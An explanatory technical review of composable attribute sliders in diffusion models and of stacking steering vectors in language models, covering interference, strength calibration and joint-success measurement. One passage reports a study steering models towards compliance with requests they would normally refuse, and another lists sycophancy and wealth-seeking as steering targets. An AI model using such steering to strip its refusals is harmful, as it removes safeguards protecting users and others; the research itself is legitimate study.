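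The gap between 14.04% and 27.22% is harder to interpret, because CompSlider and Concept Sliders used different base models. Zhu and colleagues compare each image only with others from the same method. This removes some differences between the models, but not the correlations each one has learned. In addition, four of the five tested attributes are expressions, and a face that becomes happier usually becomes less sad, so even an ideal smile slider would change some of the other scores.

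CompSlider can use all its sliders in one pass, but the test moved only one at a time. Its list of 16 attributes is fixed, and adding another would require a classifier for it and further training, whereas a user can add a concept slider without changing the others. Training CompSlider took 16 hours on eight graphics cards. If a picture contains several people, CompSlider applies each change to all of them.

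### Does the order of two sliders matter?

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with ordinary concept sliders by applying a smile slider and an age slider in both orders. Applying the smile slider first produced a young person with a closed smile. Applying the age slider first produced an open smile, even though the smile slider was set to the same value.

The weight changes of merged adapters add up to the same total in either order, so something else must have caused the difference between the images.

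The paper describes the edits as sequential but doesn't explain how the team applied them. It also states that earlier slider methods need one pass through the model for each attribute, so the team may have run the model once per slider, starting each edit from the result of the previous one. The order of the sliders could then matter. It could also matter if the sliders started at different denoising steps.

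Gandikota and colleagues designed concept sliders to combine in a single pass, so the method does not require separate passes. The example shows at most that the result of successive edits can depend on their order. Zhu and colleagues also report that the same smile setting produces different smiles at different ages, and this can happen in a merged stack too.

CompSlider receives all 16 slider values together, so it doesn't apply them in any order. Because its network is nonlinear, the effect of the smile value could still depend on the age value. The published scores don't measure this dependence.

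### Sparse directions in the text embedding

Interference can start in the text embedding, before the image model, if the embedding for an attribute such as "old" also contains other attributes. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2026) tries to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

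For Stable Diffusion XL, the embedding of each token has 2,048 numbers and the dictionary has 32,768 units, of which only 128 can be active at once. The team trained the autoencoder on 52,000 prompts covering 52 facial attributes. To add an attribute $A$ to a prompt embedding $x$, the method finds the sparse code $z_A$ for the attribute's name, decodes it and adds the result at strength $\lambda$:

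$$x' = x + \lambda\,W_{\text{dec}}\,z_A.$$

Two attributes should rarely share units by accident. If each attribute used 128 units chosen at random, two attributes would share half a unit on average. But the units' 32,768 directions can't all be perpendicular in a 2,048-dimensional space, so attributes with separate units can still overlap in the embedding. The image model can also link the attributes again later.

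Edits made with the sparse code changed the person less than edits that added the raw text embedding of the attribute. Averaged over single edits for old age, a smile and makeup, face similarity was 0.698 with the sparse code and 0.502 with the raw embedding. The edit score was also higher with the sparse code, at 4.202 compared with 3.990.

Sparsity may not explain the whole improvement. The autoencoder reconstructs an embedding as $W_{\text{dec}}z + b$, where $b$ is a constant shared by all texts, and the edit leaves $b$ out. The raw embedding still contains content common to all texts and unrelated to old age or makeup. Subtracting the average text embedding from the raw one would show how much of the improvement remains without a sparse code. The two kinds of vector may also differ in length, so the same $\lambda$ doesn't guarantee edits of the same size.

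The complete method did well on pairs, but its advantage over AttributeControl depended on the pair. Face similarity was 0.688 against AttributeControl's 0.376 for old age and a smile, but 0.628 against 0.635 for old age and makeup. The pair test didn't include the raw embedding, so it can't show whether sparse codes are the reason some pairs combine well.

All-in-One Slider is less restricted than CompSlider because users can enter attributes that weren't in the training list. The examples include celebrities and races, but the team didn't measure how well these edits work when combined. Editing photography styles required an autoencoder trained on 40 styles, and editing one person in a group required further training on 4,000 sentence pairs. Because the method starts from text, it can't use before-and-after images to define an attribute that is hard to describe.

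### Suppressing one instruction among several

*SliderEdit* starts from models that can already follow several written instructions, such as "make her laugh" and "make her hair curly". Its sliders weaken individual instructions instead of adding directions to an image. This could avoid conflicts between separately trained adapters, because the base model has already combined the edits.

The team first checked whether the model represents each instruction separately. In every attention block, they replaced the vectors for one instruction's words with the vector for a padding token, which carries no instruction. That instruction's edit disappeared while the others remained. Partial replacement gave only limited control over the edit's strength, so the team trained an adapter that acts only on the instruction's words.

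Let $P$ be the full prompt and $P_i$ one of its instructions. With the adapter switched on for $P_i$, training minimises

$$\|\hat\varepsilon_{\text{adapted}}(z,P) - \hat\varepsilon_{\text{base}}(z,P\setminus P_i)\|^2,$$

where $P\setminus P_i$ is the prompt without that instruction. The source photograph is also an input to both predictions.

The models the team measured used a simpler version of this loss, which treats the whole prompt as one instruction and trains the adapter to suppress everything. The team reports that the full version gives more independent control when a prompt has several instructions. This is the most direct test of training with several edits present, but the team provides only example images, not measurements.

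Restricting the adapter to the instruction's words made little difference for single edits. The average identity distance from the original face was 0.255 with the restriction and 0.268 when the adapter acted on all text and image tokens. Stacking edits still requires the restriction, because an adapter that acts on all tokens can't apply a separate strength to each instruction.

Some interference also comes from the base model. Changing a person's skin tone can alter their hair colour or the lighting even without an adapter. The suppression loss can't correct this, because its target is the base model's prediction. If the skin-tone instruction also changes the hair, the adapter must undo both changes to match that target, so a skin-tone slider will alter both.

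*SliderEdit++* adds a loss that pushes the effects of different instructions towards right angles. Let $\delta_a$ be the change in the model's prediction when instruction $a$ is suppressed, and $\delta_b$ the same for instruction $b$. The loss is the size of the cosine between them:

$$\frac{|\langle\delta_a,\delta_b\rangle|}{\|\delta_a\|\,\|\delta_b\|}.$$

Making the two changes more perpendicular can conflict with the suppression loss. If the adapter reproduced the base model exactly, the base model would determine both changes and the angle between them, so making them more perpendicular requires moving away from the base model's predictions. That could remove an unwanted side effect, but it could also remove an overlap that should be there. A smile and old age both change the creases around the mouth, so separating them completely might make one of the edits less realistic. Perpendicular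 effects also don't guarantee independent attributes, since the attributes can be correlated in the model's images.

SliderEdit++ uses a measure of independence that reflects interference more closely than SliderEdit's measure, distance from the original image, which also counts successful edits. In the test with several sliders, edits strengthened more consistently as a slider was raised in SliderEdit++ than in SliderEdit. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged which of two neighbouring slider positions showed the stronger edit, and the share of correct orderings rose from 65% to 78% with GPT-5 and from 67% to 79% with Claude.

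SliderEdit++ also adds three losses for smoother control, so these gains don't show that the perpendicular loss works. The paper tests the smoothness losses separately, but only with one slider. Together they raised the overall score from 0.721 to 0.812. Retraining the older SliderEdit method on the newer base model had already raised its score from 0.651 to 0.721, so the choice of base model can matter almost as much as the new losses. It would be useful to train SliderEdit++ with and without the perpendicular loss, keeping everything else the same, and compare the two versions when several sliders are moved.

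Both methods can handle new instructions without training another adapter, but only if the base model already follows those instructions. SliderEdit++ and the other methods in the comparison score lower on camera changes, for example, which suggests that the base models have trouble with these edits.

### Changes to sampling

Changing the sampling process can protect parts of an image without training a new slider. Starting sliders late preserves the layout but weakens the edits. Feynman-Kac correction can help when the learned scores are accurate, but it can make images worse when the scores are inaccurate.

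Zhu and colleagues try to keep details consistent between slider settings by starting each new generation from a previous image instead of pure noise. They add noise to the previous image at about 75% intensity, so the new image inherits some of its structure. They report better consistency but don't measure this step's effect separately, so it may contribute to CompSlider's results along with the training losses.

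SliderEdit++ offers a stronger form of protection for edits that affect only part of a photograph. The user marks a region with a mask $m$, which is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. In the last two denoising steps, the method keeps the edited latent inside the mask and restores the source image outside it, with the right amount of noise for that step:

$$z \leftarrow m\,z + (1-m)\,[(1-\sigma)\,z_{\text{source}} + \sigma\varepsilon].$$

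When the edit adds makeup to a face, this stops it from changing the background, whatever the adapter has learned. The first steps still process the whole image, which helps the edited region fit its surroundings. The team demonstrates the method with example images, including one that adds makeup to a woman's face and blue highlights to her hair.

A mask can't separate attributes that share a region. If one mask covers the whole face, an age slider can still change the smile. If a hat and a beard occupy separate regions but are edited under one combined mask, the mask protects only the area outside both, so the hat edit could still alter the beard. Editing the regions one after another would prevent this, but each edit would need its own run, and the order could matter where the regions meet. Masks are also little help with lighting or painting style, which are meant to change the whole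 picture.

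## What carries over to steering vectors in language models

Users of language models also often want several changes at once, such as answers that are short, formal and in French. One way to make each change is to add a steering vector to the model's internal activations. Users can scale and combine these vectors much like image directions, but the vectors enter the model at a different point and affect text that the model can't go back and revise.

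### How a steering vector works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token it keeps a list of a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads these numbers and adds its output to them, and their final values determine the probability of each possible next token. A steering vector is also added to the residual stream.

To make such vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, used pairs of prompts. One question offers an 8% chance of \$100 today or a 12% chance of \$200 in a month. The first prompt in the pair ends with the short-sighted answer and the second with the patient one. The team ran the model on both, recorded the residual stream at the last token, and subtracted. With $n$ questions $q_i$, answers $a_i^+$ that show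 the behaviour and answers $a_i^-$ that don't, the vector and its use are

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(q_i,a_i^+) - h(q_i,a_i^-)\right], \qquad \tilde h = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one chosen layer and $\alpha$ is the strength. Both sides use the same question, so most of its content cancels, just as the content shared by two opposing prompts cancels when a concept slider is trained. The team used 500 questions for each behaviour.

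### How it differs from an image direction

A steering vector added at layer 15 of a 32-layer language model passes through 17 more layers before it affects a word, and the model usually repeats the addition for every token it writes. Semantic guidance acts on the diffusion model's output and repeats the edit at each denoising step. Because each step revises the whole image, later steps can sometimes repair earlier damage. A language model normally can't revise a word it has already written, and that word influences everything it writes afterwards.

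Text also has no equivalent of starting an edit late to protect an image's layout. A language model generates text from the first word to the last, so a late start would only leave the opening words unsteered.

Concept sliders also differ from steering vectors in that they change weights. For a layer with input $x$, a slider adds $\alpha BAx$ to the output, so the change depends on $x$. An age slider can therefore learn to have little effect on parts of an image without people. A steering vector adds the same $\alpha v$ everywhere, so a vector for formal language shifts activations by the same amount in a greeting, a quotation and a line of code.

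Stacks of steering vectors are simpler in one respect, because vectors added in the same layer sum to a single vector, with no extra terms in that layer. They begin to interact in the nonlinear layers that follow. If the vectors are added in different layers, the later ones are added to activations that the earlier ones have already changed.

### Why the score theorems do not apply directly

The theorems about adding scores concern products of probability distributions. Adding vectors in the middle of a language model generally doesn't multiply its output distributions, because of the nonlinear layers in between. It does so only at the very end. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the probability of the next token $y$ after the text $x$ as

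$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y)\right),$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the model's final vector for the text and $\gamma(y)$ is a fixed vector for each token. Suppose a user adds several vectors to $\lambda(x)$, and $P_i$ is the distribution that vector $i$ would produce alone. The exponential turns the sum into a product:

$$P_{\text{stack}}(y) \propto P(y)\prod_i \frac{P_i(y)}{P(y)}.$$

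This is the formula behind Composable Diffusion, applied to one token. But steering at late layers can work poorly. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tried to change the output language at four depths in each of four models. At the deepest, scores were close to zero at every steering strength.

Even a correct product for each token doesn't give the correct product for whole texts. For example, suppose a two-word text starts with A or B, which are equally likely in the original model and under each of two vectors. There are two possible second words, and the original model gives each 50%. After A, each vector gives 90% to a different second word, but after B, both give 90% to the same one. Multiplying the distributions over complete texts makes B the first word 82% of the time, because only B can be followed by a word that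 is likely under both vectors. Multiplying one token at a time leaves B at 50%, because the vectors don't conflict until the second word.

The theorems therefore offer no guarantee for ordinary steering. Some practices from image models might still carry over: combining separable concepts, controlling the total strength, calibrating each direction by its effect, and measuring success both for each attribute and for all of them together.

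### Do separable concepts combine best?

Park and colleagues give a reason to expect this. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and sex are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't undergo both changes. This condition is weaker than the one for images, since the two concepts can still be correlated in ordinary text.

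The argument takes two lines. At the final vector $\lambda$, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are $\lambda^{\top}[\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})]$. Adding $c\,v$ to $\lambda$ changes them by

$$c\,v^{\top}[\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})].$$

Park and colleagues prove that a suitable vector for sex has a positive dot product with the difference between "queen" and "king", and a dot product of zero with the difference between "roi" and "king". Adding it therefore makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds of "roi" against "king". The changes in log-odds add up, so if every pair of concepts in a stack is separable and each concept has such a vector, each concept's odds depend only on the strength of its own vector. This holds for any number of vectors, but only if they are added at the end of the network.

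A vector made from contrasting prompts may capture more than the intended concept. If the French prompts are about men more often than the English ones, the difference between them can include some maleness. Image sliders for age pick up race in the same way.

Checking the angle between two vectors isn't a reliable test either. Park and colleagues point out that one can stretch or skew the space of token vectors, and apply the opposite change to the text vectors, without altering any output probability. The angles do change, so an ordinary cosine partly reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates. They propose measuring angles with

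$$\langle \gamma,\gamma' \rangle = \gamma^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma',$$

where the covariance is taken over the model's vocabulary. Under their assumptions, separable concepts are perpendicular in this measure.

Kang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether such concepts combine well. They steered two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, towards three attributes: another language, shorter answers, and compliance with requests the model would normally refuse. They applied each vector at a layer and strength that had worked well for it alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they applied the language vector at layer 6 and the other two at layer 14.

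The language and compliance vectors were almost perpendicular, and steering with both worked better than a written instruction in all four models. Combining language with brevity, whose vectors overlapped slightly in late layers, generally worked worse than an instruction, and the results varied more from one language to another. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the compliance vector lowered the score only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped with it most in late layers. Kang and colleagues call this preliminary support for a link between the angle separating two vectors and how well they combine.

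The results of the comparison with instructions may depend more on how well the instructions work than on the angles between the vectors. Developers train these models to follow requests for brevity and to resist requests for forbidden content, so an instruction is a strong baseline for one pair and a weak one for the other. The vectors also entered at different layers, so the model never added them directly to each other. The angle between their versions in the same late layer is therefore only an indirect measure of how they interact.

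A more basic problem with using right angles as evidence is that almost any two vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In the 4,096 dimensions used by Llama-3-8B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, an angle of roughly 89 degrees. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of Park and colleagues' work, reports the same orthogonality practically everywhere, including between concepts that shouldn't be orthogonal.

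In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured 28 contrasts between languages in three models, using the covariance-adjusted angle. Most contrasts that didn't share a language were nearly perpendicular, but the team acknowledges that this could be a result of the high dimension, so they looked at the exceptions. Those overlaps matched known relationships between languages, which is better evidence that the angles are meaningful. However, adding the vectors shifted the odds of individual words but changed the generated text little. A nearly perpendicular angle may help two vectors combine, but it doesn't show that either can control the text.

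### Controlling the total strength

Large edits can push image models outside what they have learned, and large changes to a language model's activations should have the same effect. *SYNC* (2026), a paper on steering towards several personas, argues that summing vectors moves the activations so far that a user can safely combine only a limited number of them.

Even a single vector can push some activations too far. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, note that most steering methods shift every activation by a constant, although the spread of the activations can differ between the original and the desired behaviour. Suppose one activation has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 in ordinary text, and mean 3 and standard deviation 1 in the desired text. The constant shift is then 3, which turns a value of 4 into 7,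 four standard deviations above the mean of the desired text. A map that also halves the spread turns 4 into 5, only two standard deviations above that mean. Adding more vectors can shift an already unusual value again.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested how to combine vectors without losing coherence. They made vectors for 36 writing styles, such as rhetorical questions, sarcasm and rhyme, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each one, they searched for the layer and strength that gave the strongest style while average coherence stayed at 75 out of 100 or higher. They then combined pairs in four ways:

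- Orthogonalised: subtract from the second vector its component along the first, then add them at their tuned strengths.
- Different layers: add each vector at its own layer and tuned strength.
- Tuned mean: multiply each vector by its tuned strength and take the average.
- Unit norm: scale the vectors to length 1, average them, and multiply by one fixed strength.

Language models scored both the style and the coherence of the results from 0 to 100.

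| Method for two vectors | Qwen, style | Qwen, coherence | Llama, style | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Every method weakened the styles by 16 to 40 points compared with using one vector at a time. The first two methods, which keep the full tuned strengths, produced the least coherent text. This is partly due to the tuning. If a vector is already as strong as coherence allows, adding a second at full strength is likely to make the text incoherent. The best strengths for single vectors are therefore a bad starting point for combining them.

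Removing the overlap between steering vectors didn't solve the problem, and neither did making character adapters perpendicular in image models. But removing the overlap is a weak test of separability, because it changes nothing when the vectors belong to different layers.

The unit-norm method has the opposite problem as more vectors are combined. Subbiah and colleagues set its fixed strength to twice the typical length of a steering vector. If the vectors are perpendicular, averaging $k$ of them gives each style a push of $2/k$ and the whole edit a length of $2/\sqrt{k}$, both measured in multiples of that typical length. The table compares this with adding vectors of typical length.

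| Vectors | Push per style, averaged | Total length, averaged | Push per style, added | Total length, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

So the edit gets smaller as more directions are added. This fits the results Subbiah and colleagues got when they combined up to four styles in emails and summaries. Text steered with unit-norm vectors became more coherent, but the styles faded. With four vectors, most of the methods produced no measurable style. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the strength as vectors are added. Multiplying it by $\sqrt{k}$ would keep the combined vector's length constant, and multiplying it by $k$ would keep each vector's push constant, but no setting does both.

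Experiments by van der Weij and colleagues suggest that total strength isn't the only thing that matters when combining vectors. They combined vectors for five behaviours: short-sightedness, wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration and political sycophancy. They tried both sums and averages, with and without individually tuned strengths, and both added and subtracted the result, giving eight versions. Only short-sightedness still changed substantially in the intended direction. Adding the combined vector generally reduced opposition to immigration, while subtracting the vector increased it. A vector being too weak or too strong wouldn't explain that reversal, but overlap with the other vectors could.

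Adding the five vectors at five different layers, from 11 to 15, improved the results. Short-sightedness and wealth-seeking changed about as much as when each vector was used alone. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded less reliably. Sycophancy didn't respond, but its vector hadn't worked alone either. At a strength of 1, the model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points.

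Applying the vectors at separate layers worked fairly well for van der Weij and colleagues but gave incoherent text in the study of writing styles. One likely reason is that they measured behaviour with questions that need only a single-token answer, such as A or B, so a stack of vectors could score well without the model having to write a coherent paragraph. The writing-style study also used strengths tuned close to the limit.

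### Calibrating strengths by their effects

Steering vectors in language models, like sliders in image models, are unlikely to have equal effects at equal settings. Calibration greatly reduced the differences between image sliders. Kang and colleagues scaled all their vectors to length 1 but still needed strengths of 4 to 8 for the Llama models and 40 to 80 for the Qwen models. When van der Weij and colleagues tuned each behaviour separately at layer 15, the best strength for adding a vector ranged from 0.5 for agreeableness to 2 for short-sightedness. Their test with five layers used the same strength for every vector, so some of the unreliable results may come from poor calibration. They expect separate strengths to work better.

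Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues tried to build a common scale into the method. Their Linear-AcT (AcT is short for Activation Transport) learns a map $T(a) = \omega a + \beta$ for each activation $a$, which makes the distribution of activations in ordinary text resemble the distribution in the desired text. The user's setting $\lambda$ moves part of the way:

$$a \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,T(a).$$

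At $\lambda = 1$, the activations should match those of the desired text. The same method works in image models, using prompts that mention a style and prompts that don't. The team compared it with ITI-C, which adds a constant vector found by a classifier.

| Model and goal | Best strength, ITI-C | Best strength, Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, less toxic text | 8 | 1 |
| Llama3-8B, less toxic text | 3 | 1 |
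| Gemma2-2B, text about a chosen concept | about 5 | about 1 |
| Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B, truthful answers | 2 | 1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, painting or drawing style | 2 | 1 |
| FLUX, painting or drawing style | 1 | 1 |

At a setting of 1, Linear-AcT cut the share of Gemma2-2B's continuations that were toxic from 4.17% to 0.56%. On Stable Diffusion XL, it raised the share of images with the requested style from about 12% to about 95%. Matching the distribution of activations gives a much more consistent scale than multiplying a constant vector, and this is the clearest case of a finding that holds in both language and image models.

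However, it does so for only one concept at a time. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) later combined pairs of such maps in Gemma2-2B in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, using the concepts day, night, elephant, football and fishing. They had the model continue the phrase "Once upon a time" 200 times for each setting and used another language model to judge which concepts appeared.

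They compared Linear-AcT with a new method, LinEAS. Linear-AcT fits its maps one layer at a time, whereas LinEAS trains the maps in all layers together, so the training accounts for each map's effect on later layers. LinEAS can also include a penalty that leaves most activations unchanged. Both methods learn each concept separately. If two concepts appeared independently, each at the rate it reaches alone, the joint rate would be roughly the square of the single rate.

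| Method | One concept, used alone | Both concepts, if independent | Both concepts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-AcT | 82% | about 67% | 1.3% |
| LinEAS without the penalty | 73% | about 53% | 16% |

With the penalty, the joint rate for LinEAS rose to 19%. When given a written instruction to include both concepts, the model did so in 17% of texts, so the task is hard for this small model. Some pairs, such as day and night, also don't fit easily into one short text. Still, the method that worked better for single concepts did far worse on pairs, as happened with image sliders for age, smiles and makeup.

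The algebra shows one way in which calibration can break down. The team applied one map to the output of the other. If the first map is $\omega_1 a + \beta_1$ and the second is $\omega_2 a + \beta_2$, the result is

$$\omega_1\omega_2\,a + \omega_2\beta_1 + \beta_2.$$

The second map multiplies the first map's shift by $\omega_2$, so $\omega_2 = 0.5$ halves it. The total shift also depends on the order of the maps. With the same $\omega_2$, $\omega_1 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 3$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, it is 2.5 in this order and 4 in the reverse order. Each map was also fitted to ordinary activations, but the map applied second receives activations that the other has already changed. Plain steering vectors avoid the multiplication, but their effects still depend on how the other vectors have changed the activations in later layers.

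Even a single vector's calibrated strength may not carry over to another task. Subbiah and colleagues tuned their vectors on short general questions and then used them for emails and summaries. Second-person narration and headings became much weaker, while tweet style became stronger. It would be safer to calibrate stacked vectors together, on the kind of text the user wants.

### Measuring each attribute and the whole set

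An average score can hide the loss of one attribute in text as well as in images. For Qwen, the unit-norm method at layer 20 had the best average style score for pairs, but one style scored 63.0 and the other 49.7.

Kang and colleagues combine scores with the harmonic mean, which falls sharply when any one score is low. But they first average each score over all responses, so the result doesn't show whether the attributes appeared together in the same response. If half the responses are in the requested language, only the other half are compliant, and all are relevant, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Their harmonic mean is 0.6, although no response is both compliant and in the requested language.

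Counting only the responses that meet every requirement avoids this. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues did so in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026), for requirements that software can check, such as language, word count and the use of capital letters. They tested 1,000 prompts for each combination on Qwen3-8B. Their own method first learns an input token for each behaviour, then learns a token that means "and" from pairs of behaviours. They left some behaviours out of the second stage.

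| Share of responses meeting every requirement | Pairs | Pairs with held-back behaviours | Triples | Triples with held-back behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 17.6% |
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Learned tokens | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% |

Nothing was held out of training for the first three methods, so their lower rates in those columns only mean that the combinations are harder. One combination is German in title case, which conflicts with German capitalization rules.

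The steering vectors failed almost completely, but adding them together may not have been the cause. The experiment used one layer and one strength for every behaviour, chosen from tests on single behaviours. A vector can also make a text shorter without bringing it to between 50 and 70 words, and even single vectors of this kind are known to be much less effective than instructions at meeting exact requirements. Even the few successful responses scored only 1.1 out of 5 for quality, which suggests that the strength was too high for several vectors at once. Distinguishing interference from a weak vector requires the success rate of each vector alone, measured in the same way as the joint rate.

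The adapters are more like concept sliders than steering vectors are, because they also change weights. Radevski and colleagues merged the adapters with a technique that reduces interference, and most pairs worked. Judging by this test, findings about combining sliders seem more likely to carry over to adapters in language models than to steering vectors. But the adapters also learned from far more examples than a steering vector needs, so their advantage may come partly from better training.

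When joint success is measured with unreliable checks, their errors can compound. If a judge detects each attribute in 90% of the texts that contain it, and its errors are independent, it will find all three attributes in only 73% of the texts that contain them all. Exact checks avoid this, and they are available for far more properties of text than of images. Matched comparisons are harder for text, because two texts can diverge completely after one different word, while two images generated from the same starting noise often keep the same layout.

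### Stacks in both kinds of model

Linear-AcT and LinEAS are useful for comparing language and image models because each applies the same kind of map to both. In images, however, the two papers test only one style or concept at a time. Rodríguez and colleagues showed ten people images steered by ITI-C, Linear-AcT and LinEAS and asked which best combined the prompt with the style. People chose LinEAS 63% of the time and Linear-AcT 24%, although the two methods' automated style scores were almost the same, at 0.30 and 0.29. Neither result shows how the methods would handle two styles at once. In text, Linear-AcT failed on pairs of concepts, and its single-concept scores gave no sign of this.

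The image models in the first paper, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX, also needed only four denoising steps, and the model in the second needed one. The tests therefore provide little evidence about edits repeated over dozens of steps, and this repetition is one of the main differences between steering diffusion models and steering language models.

None of the studies discussed here directly compares stacks in language and image models. LinEAS would be a good method for this. A team could learn maps for the same concepts in each kind of model, adjust the maps until each succeeded equally often on its own, and then combine two, three and four of them. Comparing the joint success rates with those expected from independent edits would show whether stacks fail at a similar size in text and in images. Running the image model with few and then many denoising steps would show how much repeating the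 edits at each step matters.
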